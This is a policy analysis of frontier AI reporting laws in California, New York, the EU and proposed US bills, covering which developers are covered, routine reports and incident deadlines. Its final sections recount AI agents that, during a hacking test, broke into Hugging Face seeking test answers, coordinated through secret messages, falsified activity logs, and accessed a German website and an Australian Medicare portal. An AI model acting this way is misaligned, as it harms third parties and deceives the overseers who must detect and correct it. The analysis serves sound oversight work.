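A large public company earns $40 billion a year, has spent $15 billion on AI in three years and sells access to the model in the worked example. A private laboratory has no revenue, has spent $2 billion from investors and uses an equally large model only internally. A small firm with $5 million in revenue downloads a model of the same size that another developer has published, and trains it further using 10^23 operations.

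| Law | Public company | Laboratory with no revenue | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developer | Lowest tier | Probably outside |
| RAISE Act | Large developer, must register | Lowest tier, no registration | Probably outside |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Uncertain before release | Probably outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Lowest tier, no registration | Unclear |

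All four laws cover the public company. The laboratory is the most worrying case, because it has an equally powerful model but has to tell officials very little about it. Developers in the lowest American tier must publish a short report when they release a model, and this laboratory has released nothing. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but not send the regular summaries of internal risks required of larger companies. Officials might not hear of the laboratory until something went wrong, and then only if it reported the incident as the law requires.

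The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its civil penalties for failing to report cover only large developers, so smaller ones have little reason to comply. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to every tier of developer.

European law has a different gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The laboratory could argue that its model is still at that stage, even if its staff use it every day.

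If the laboratory earned $60 million from a trial product, it would become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but it would stay in the lowest tier in California and New York until its revenue passed $500 million a year.

Whether the small firm is covered depends on whose computing power counts. SB 53 includes the original training run in a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the small firm itself used only 10^23 operations. The FRONTIER Act also counts the original run but lacks that phrase, so a strict official might treat the adapted model as a new frontier model and the firm as its developer. A clearer definition would help both firms and officials.

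Under EU guidelines, a firm that modifies a model usually takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. In this case the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, 400 times what the firm used. If a firm cannot know the original figure, it can instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The fraction is only a guide to whether the modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. A firm can sometimes remove a model's safeguards with very little further training, so a modification well below the threshold could still matter.

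### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these calculations by making the company itself the subject of the law. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Legislators could raise or lower the figure.

Their argument rests partly on the weaknesses of compute as a measure and partly on dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other knows about biological weapons. A law that applied to each model separately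 could fail to cover any of these dangers.

Some advocates of regulating AI developers as companies compare them with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so American law regulates many financial institutions as companies. AI developers likewise keep changing and operating their models after release. The companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models, which makes them easier for legislators to follow.

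The comparison is more persuasive about what the duties should cover than about which developers should have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds because better methods, perhaps discovered by AI systems, could produce powerful models with less computing power. Those methods would also make powerful models cheaper, so a company that spent $200 million on such a model would escape their spending test as well as a compute test.

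Spending is also open to dispute. A draft statute by Ball counts research costs as companies recognise them under standard American accounting rules. A laboratory that bought $3 billion of chips and spread the cost over five years might show only $600 million in its first-year accounts, below the sample threshold of $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by counting money when a company pays or owes it, regardless of how it appears in the accounts. Officials would still have to decide which salaries and machines count towards AI development in a company that does many other things.

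Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also includes a test of whether a company's research aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing" human thought. This could lead to a dispute over the company's intentions before it has filed any reports.

Lawmakers can combine tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves mention a hybrid, in which a model brings a company under the law and the duties then cover the whole company. The American laws already work partly this way. The simplest improvement would be to apply the heavier duties to developers that meet either test rather than both, so that spending alone would be enough. A power to designate individual developers, like the Commission's power to designate models, could then cover the developer of a cheap but dangerous model that met none of the numerical tests.

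### Finding a developer that does not come forward

These tests depend on figures that the developer holds. New York and the FRONTIER Act would both make large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model. A company would have to list its addresses, its contacts and, if it is privately held, every owner of at least 5 percent. Officials would publish a list of registered companies. New York's registration lasts two years unless the details change, and the federal one would last one year.

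The penalties for staying off the register are small. New York can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act would set the penalty at $10,000 a day, about $3.7 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion. Registration therefore works best for companies that already intend to comply. The laboratory with no revenue would not have to register. Extending registration to the lowest tier would give officials its name and add little burden.

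In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission of each model within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Notice can be due before the crossing because developers plan and set aside computing power well before training, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The model in the worked example would pass the EU threshold on the sixth day of training, but its developer would have known this before training began. The Commission can also designate a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, but only if it discovers the model.

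Companies that rent out computing power could help an office find the developers it should cover. Heim, Fist and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposed that cloud providers keep records of very large customers and verify some of what they do. A provider could do this without reading a customer's data or inspecting its model, because it already knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It would be unlikely to miss a customer using 50,000 chips for 69 days, and patterns of use can help distinguish a training run from serving a model to users. The office could compare providers' reports with its register and write to any customer that was missing.

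None of the four laws requires these reports. If lawmakers added them, the reporting threshold would have to be lower than the threshold for covering developers. If a customer moved the run in the worked example between three providers, it might use 4 × 10^25 operations with each, and no provider would see 10^26. With a reporting threshold of 10^25, all three would report, and the office could add up the figures.

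Cloud reports would miss developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest AI companies. To cover those developers, officials would need reports from data centre operators or from companies that sell chips in large numbers. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognise from patterns of computing use, because a model generating practice answers can look much like one serving customers. A cloud provider's report could give an office reason to ask questions, but the office would still need the developer's records to know whether the law applied.

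## What developers should report routinely

Routine reports, which a developer files on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, give a monitoring body background to compare an accident with. Officials who hear from a developer only after an accident may not know whether the model involved was new, what else the company was using it for, or whether its staff had seen the same behaviour in tests months earlier. Routine reports can also allow a warning before anyone is harmed.

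### Six kinds of information

| Information | What a report would contain | Warning it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Expected dates, computing power, location and purpose | A much more capable model is coming, so testers and defenders should prepare |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Scores, methods, and how hard the testers tried | A model can help make a weapon or break into common software |
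| Models in internal deployment | Which unreleased models staff use, for what work, and what systems the models can reach | A powerful model could damage outside systems or the company's own safeguards before release |
| AI's share of the company's own research | How much work AI systems do alone and how much of it people review | Progress may soon outrun officials' plans, or people may be losing control of the work |
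| Security of model weights | Who holds copies, where, and how the company protects them | A criminal group or foreign state could steal the model |
| Changes to the safety framework | The old and new wording, with reasons | The company has loosened a safeguard, perhaps to make room for a coming release |

Training plans give officials the most time to prepare. The training run described in the previous section lasts 69 days, so an office that learned of it six months before it began would have more than eight months before the model was finished. The office could use that time to hire virologists or arrange for software companies to fix weaknesses the model might find.

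Test results are hard to interpret alone, because a low score can mean either that the model is harmless or that the test was weak. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a biology report might include besides the score: the size and skills of the testing team, any extra training or tools they gave the model, and how much the model improved on methods that don't use AI. The last item matters when deciding whether to issue a warning, because a model that only repeats what a search engine already offers may not justify one.

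Some reports are more informative when officials read them together. Suppose a developer plans a training run with ten times the computing power of its last model, due to finish in March. In January, it revises its safety framework to raise the hacking-test score that triggers extra safeguards. Either report could have an innocent explanation, but an office that had both would have good reason to ask, before March, what the company expects the new model to do.

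### Who should receive which details

Kolt and colleagues designed a reporting system that sorts information by how much it would help a developer's competitors. Only government receives details of development and deployment, including a model's architecture, its training data and methods, current and upcoming training runs, and figures on how customers use the model. Information about risks and safeguards goes to government, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

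Under this plan, an incident report to a rival would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out how the developer built the model. In cybersecurity, only officials would see the locations of data centres and the list of known flaws in the training software. Rivals and outside experts would see the results of attempts to break into the system and evidence that a model could write malicious software or copy itself.

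Officials can use the reports to plan regulation and call in specialists. Other developers can check their own models for the reported problems, and outside experts can advise officials on what to ask for next. Developers would receive reports only if they also contributed them, which would give them a reason to join and stop them from learning from their rivals' mistakes while hiding their own.

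Kolt and colleagues would also divide information among government agencies. A biosecurity agency might receive evidence about pathogens that a cybersecurity agency doesn't need. Under their proposal, officials would need secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the authority to respond before receiving sensitive details. Kolt and colleagues describe this combination as a new capacity for governments to build.

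Two problems would arise early. First, some information that rivals ought to learn may also be a valuable commercial secret, such as a new safeguard that makes a model follow instructions. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and offer examples instead of a rule. Second, they propose removing developers' names from potentially embarrassing reports before rivals and experts read them, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the name, as they partly concede.

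The proposal by Noam Kolt and his co-authors also seems to share some biological results too widely. Their list of information for rival developers and outside experts includes evidence that a model can suggest enhancements to a controlled pathogen. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. An office could instead tell other developers that the ability exists and which safeguards reduce it, and give the experimental detail only to people who must repeat the test. Kolt did the work while at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of his co-authors, so it is unsurprising that the proposal protects commercial secrets. Still, developers may not report candidly without that protection.

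Competition law could also discourage such exchanges. The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports that fear of antitrust enforcement had kept AI companies from cooperating on some safety matters. It notes that the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement approved by the president. The same act was the legal basis for the first federal reporting system.

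### The federal attempt of 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

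Commerce's notice in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what the order required companies to report:

- current and planned training, and the protection of that training against attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and the measures taken in response
- other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

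Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also required the Commerce Department to write rules for American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services, covering large training runs by foreign customers. Together, these duties could have helped officials find developers that did not come forward.

An executive order needs a statute behind it to bind private companies. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, and section 705 of that act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to support national defence. An indefinite duty to report was a new use of this power, which the Commerce Department had mostly used for one-off surveys of industries that supply the military. According to *Existing Authorities*, the department had last surveyed the AI sector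 in 1994.

Some Republican politicians, libertarian writers and industry lobbyists objected to the choice of statute, arguing that the act was meant to increase production, not to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War defence law in an order that also covered discrimination and lost jobs. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds the objectors' public legal arguments weak but accepts that such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 was unusual. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush warned that collecting industrial data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

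Commerce answered with a defence reason for each question. It wanted to know how companies trained and tested models because military suppliers would build those models into aircraft, missile launchers and security software, where a malfunction could kill people. It wanted to know about dangerous capabilities because hostile states and other groups might use them. The test results it named covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating real or virtual events, and self-replication. A civilian monitoring office would ask many of the same questions.

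On 26 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. Major AI developers and providers of computing power had sent initial responses by the time the department proposed a permanent reporting system in September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The department released the proposal on 9 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). It accepted public comments until 11 October.

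Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months. Those that had answered the survey would have reported only additions and changes. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep confirming for seven more quarters that nothing had changed, so officials would have noticed if it resumed work. Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential.

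The proposal never became a final rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect reports, so the quarterly system ended before its first filing. Section 705 remained in place but was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Officials had one set of survey answers and no means of updating them, although the industry's leading models changed within months.

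Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on companies' consent. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order provides for limited government access to models before release, for less than the 90 days in an earlier outline, and explicitly bans licensing. Early access lets officials examine a nearly finished model, but it gives them little notice of training plans and no regular account of how the company uses AI in its own research.

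### What developers must report now

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

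The other report is confidential and covers models that the public may never see. Every three months, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the closest American law comes to giving the government regular information about internal deployment. But developers do not have to list the models in use or send the full assessments, and they can switch to "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. A company could therefore comply by sending a few pages twice a year.

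The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it must also describe the provider's evaluations and their results, and any adversarial testing. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each model with systemic risk by the time they release it.

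The comparison below uses the duties that apply to large developers in California and to models with systemic risk in the EU.

| Information | Commerce proposal, 2024 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Yes, six months ahead | No | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Red-team results | Public summary at release | Results on request |
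| Internal deployment | No separate heading | Confidential risk summaries, normally quarterly | Unclear before release |
| AI's share of company research | No separate heading | No separate heading | No separate heading |
| Security of weights | Ownership and protective measures | Described in the published framework | Duty to protect the model, with details on request |
| Changes to the safety framework | No | Material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Signatories of the code send updates |

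California's greatest weakness in this comparison is that its officials get no notice of training runs. They may read a careful account of last quarter's risks without knowing that a far larger model will finish training next month. The AI Office gets that notice but must know what to request afterwards, and even extensive documentation is of little use unless someone reads it in time. None of the three systems includes a direct question about how much of a company's research AI now carries out.

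### Reporting on automated AI research

ARI's blueprint would fill that gap. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco presented it as a response to cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The blueprint treats internal use of a model as deployment, so the federal safety standards and examinations described earlier would apply even if the company never sold the model. It also adds separate reports on automated AI research.

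ARI gives three reasons for singling out this subject. AI systems that speed up research could make every other danger, from hacking to biological weapons, arrive sooner. People tend to supervise less as automation grows, so officials who wait will find less human oversight to examine. Researchers also disagree about whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle the question have reasons to keep it private.

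Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter. If a developer discovered a material change in how much of its research AI does, it would report the change within four business days. The reports would rely mainly on measures that an outsider could check from records, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own. Developers could add estimates of how many hours of researchers' work AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. The public would see summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry.

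The reports would also describe human review. ARI asks whether people can and do intervene before AI-produced work enters the rest of the company's research, and whether they have enough time and information to judge it. Companies would support their answers with figures such as the share of AI outputs that a person examined. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 changes to a company's code and staff review 200 of them. If the systems later make 5,000 changes and staff can still review only 200, the share reviewed falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. Such a drop could justify a warning even if no test had yet shown the model to be dangerous.

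Measures that companies design for themselves are a poor substitute. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in its new R&D Automation Index that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, but it depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, how the company divides research into pieces, and how it weights them. A rival that made different choices could report 10 percent or 60 percent for similar work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

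Auditable measures need common definitions too. A company might have 1,000 units of computing power, of which its AI agents use 50 to plan experiments and write code, and the experiments they start use another 600. The share of computing power used autonomously is 5 percent if the company counts only the agents, and 65 percent if it also counts the experiments. An auditor could confirm either number, so officials would have to fix the counting rule before comparing two developers. If a company keeps its own measure unchanged, that measure can still show a trend within the company.

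On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an ARI proposal that would require firms to tell the US government more about how they use AI to build new models. The proposal had no legal force. At the time, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was working out the government's relationship with developers.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

The value of a reporting schedule depends on how fast the things it covers change. If a capability doubles every *d* months, a report that is *t* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(t/d). For example, if the capability doubles every four months, a three-month-old report understates it by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7.

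| Age of the report | Factor if capability doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Four business days (about six days) | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| One month | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Three months | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| Six months | 2.83 | 1.81 |

One way to measure a model's capability is by the length of task it can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If a report gives eight hours, the developer's best model three months later would manage about thirteen and a half. Under quarterly filing, the figures officials hold can be more than three months old. If a company takes measurements on the last day of a quarter and files a month later, those figures will be four months old just before the next report arrives, and the true figure will have doubled.

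The calculation assumes steady growth, but danger may not grow steadily. A model might suddenly become useful at one step in making a virus, with no earlier trend to extrapolate. Other facts, such as the location of a data centre, go out of date slowly. The formula is most useful for choosing which items need frequent updates, such as test results and automated research rather than descriptions of company structure. Plans for the next six months, which Commerce asked for, help with the delay because officials can expect a new model before its test results exist.

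Companies can also file when a specified event occurs. Listed companies in the United States already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter on Form 10-Q and announce certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. ARI borrowed its timetable from these forms. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the securities system itself, with a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents and a permanent section on AI in annual reports.

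The proposal by Strauss and colleagues would inform investors, but it would not cover large private firms unless Congress reversed 2012 changes that let them avoid public reporting. Strauss and colleagues also want to focus on material effects on the business instead of what they call abstract capabilities. A monitoring office needs a different test, because a laboratory result that has no effect on profits could still show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

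Event reports arrive quickly, but the developer decides whether an event has happened. If it files nothing, officials cannot easily tell whether there was nothing to report or the developer failed to report it. A quarterly deadline removes that doubt because a missing report is itself a breach. Quarterly reports also show gradual change. Anthropic's index rose by an average of about one percentage point a week over six months, and a manager might not have felt obliged to make a four-day filing in any of those weeks.

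The two methods therefore work best together. Events should be defined narrowly enough that staff do not have to debate what is "material". Good triggers are the start of a training run above the threshold, the first internal use of a new frontier model, a test score that crosses a limit set in the developer's own framework, and the loosening of a safeguard. A cumulative trigger would catch slower changes. For example, a developer could be required to report when the share of its research led by AI has risen five percentage points since its last filing. Kolt and colleagues left open whether dates or capability thresholds should prompt reports, noting that thresholds are harder to define.

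Developers may need to report urgent facts in less than a month. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which offers developers protection from some lawsuits in return for disclosure. But he warned that its 30-day delay could be too long in a crisis, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Capability grows only about 19 percent in a month even in the faster case above, so his concern is stronger for a model that is already dangerous, which customers could misuse throughout those 30 days.

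### Keeping the burden down

Companies object that reporting takes engineers and lawyers away from other work, and that overlapping laws make them describe the same model several times. The complaint about overlap has some force. California and the EU each require their own documents, New York soon will, and Congress has considered adding more requirements. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes disclosure duties in the June House draft. In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Industry groups have asked for a single federal guideline on transparency to replace several state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*.

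One form could serve most of these authorities. Developers would enter each fact once, under common definitions, and each office would receive the parts it is legally entitled to see. Kolt and colleagues' division of recipients would fit this form well. The offices would have to agree on wording and deadlines, but Congress would not have to displace state laws. The main danger is that someone who broke into the shared system could steal every developer's secrets at once, so the most sensitive details, such as the protections around model weights, may need to go to one office separately.

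Commerce's 2024 design would also save work, because a company with nothing new to report would send only a short affirmation, as AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) notes in its summary of the rule. The affirmation would still show officials that someone at the company considered the question, but it could become a habit, with someone ticking the same box each quarter without checking. Requiring companies to name a responsible executive and provide fresh figures for test results and automated research would make careless answers riskier.

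Much of the remaining work would fall on companies that already collect the information. A developer planning a training run on tens of thousands of chips has to know its dates and computing power, and any serious safety framework requires test results. Producing new measures of automated research would take more work, at least at first. Officials would also have to read everything companies submit, and an office with a handful of specialists would learn more from ten well-defined figures each quarter than from several hundred pages of company prose.

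## Reporting incidents and near misses

An incident report is a report that a developer must send when something goes wrong, rather than waiting for its next routine filing. Lawmakers who create this duty must decide which events count, whether someone must already have been hurt, and whether to include events during training and testing. They must also decide when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and what the report must contain. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company, and California officials said the state had no right to a report because of the choices it had made on these questions.

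### Which events count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The version from the New York State Senate has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
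- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft. Early warning of such a theft is especially valuable because nobody can recall the copies. The catastrophic-risk category applies only to very large disasters, which officials would already have heard about from the news.

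The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same four categories but would make stolen weights and loss of control reportable even when no one is killed or injured. However, the bill does not define "loss of control". A company might argue that it controls any model it can still switch off, while a strict official might count a coding assistant that deletes a file against instructions. A workable definition would cover a model that acts on systems its developer did not authorise it to use, or that continues after staff try to stop it.

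Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a broader bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its testers, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems. It also covers discoveries that a model could help people make weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or automate AI research. These discoveries are more like test results than incidents, so the bill would give officials some of the information that current American laws don't require in routine reports.

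The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death meets this definition, whereas the American catastrophic-risk category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention separately.

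### Events during training and testing

Some early proposals covered only models already available to the public. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) drew on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences to design a compulsory system for incidents after deployment. Such a system would miss accidents that happen while only a company's own staff are using its newest models, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

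The American state laws cover unreleased models, and their report forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. California's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when developers designed the test to produce deception. It covers a model that lies when testers tempt it to, but not one that lies to its developer during a test of its hacking skills. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it says that California expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July.

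Moran's bill has a narrower exception. A developer could leave a model's behaviour out of its reports only if a test designed to elicit that behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not in use outside testing, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do outside testing. European law is less clear about models not yet placed on the market, for the reasons given in the section on coverage.

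### Deadlines and contents

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is harm necessary? | In three of four categories | In three of four categories | In one of four categories | Yes under the Act; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement |
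| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to law enforcement | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Amendments as necessary | Every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
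| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved | Same as SB 53 | Date, why the event qualifies, internal use, and anything later rules add | Harm, chain of events and response at first; causes later |

The California entries come from the statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the European reports, which are submitted in stages. Europe allows more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because an attack can spread from one company to another within hours.

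In all four texts, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. New York's text also gives two starting points joined by "or", so a company could argue that it may wait for the later one, a formal determination by its own lawyers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by using reasonable belief as the only starting point. Lawmakers could also start the period when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident, and require the monitoring needed to notice it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop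 models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

The 24-hour rule may leave out the monitoring body. If a Californian developer discovers an immediate danger to life, it can satisfy the rule by calling the police, and the Office of Emergency Services might not hear about the danger for another two weeks. Requiring the developer to send the office the same message would add almost no work.

Short deadlines lead to incomplete reports because staff are still trying to understand the event, so Europe asks for more detail over time. Similarly, when a full report would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, then a thorough account once the event is over or officials ask for one. They would also allow longer deadlines for many less urgent incidents.

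California never asks for the thorough account. A company could comply fully with a date, a sentence explaining why the event qualifies, another describing it and a tick for internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know after a break-in by AI agents:

- what instructions and incentives the developer gave the models
- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public versions
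- how long the developer took to detect and stop the intrusion
- whether it had seen similar behaviour before
- when it plans to run the models again, and with what protection

Moran's bill comes closer to this list, because it asks for known causes and safeguard failures, along with updates as the company learns more.

### The Hugging Face break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

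The deadlines below run from 20 July, when OpenAI had clear grounds to believe that its models were involved.

| Text | Did it require a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials, though the deception category leaves room for argument | 4 August, if it applied |
| RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force; the same doubt would have arisen | 23 July |
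| FRONTIER Act | No, because it was not law; its wording would probably cover the event as a loss of control | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No, because it was not law; its wording would almost certainly cover the event | 27 July |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |

Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception category could have required a report in California. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that no public evidence yet showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local recounts that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This makes deception much easier to establish. The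 exception for tests probably did not apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI had not designed to produce deception.

Hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack that nobody ordered, which is reasonable evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could still argue otherwise, because the financial loss was limited and an attack on one technology company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August, before the investigators published their findings, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

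That is a sensible aim, but under the present definition a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it has to report anything. Those are the most difficult questions, and officials need the report to help answer them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The attorney general announced an investigation, and California has since sued OpenAI.

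GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The Commission could not yet have enforced the reporting duty, because its powers began on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duty applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, than to the unreleased model working with it.

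OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before every deadline in the table. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. The reporting duty matters more when the victim has not noticed the incident. Mission Local also lists later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the German case before Reuters reported it in September.

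### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI was slower to report an intrusion in Australia. In June 2026 its AI systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

Whenever in August OpenAI learned of the access, a limit of 72 hours, five days or seven days would have required an earlier report. The report would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. None of the American texts would have helped Australia directly, because none requires a developer to notify the organisation that its model has entered. California's law allows the state to pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A direct duty to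 warn victims would let them close accounts and change passwords while officials were still deciding whether the event met a legal definition.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

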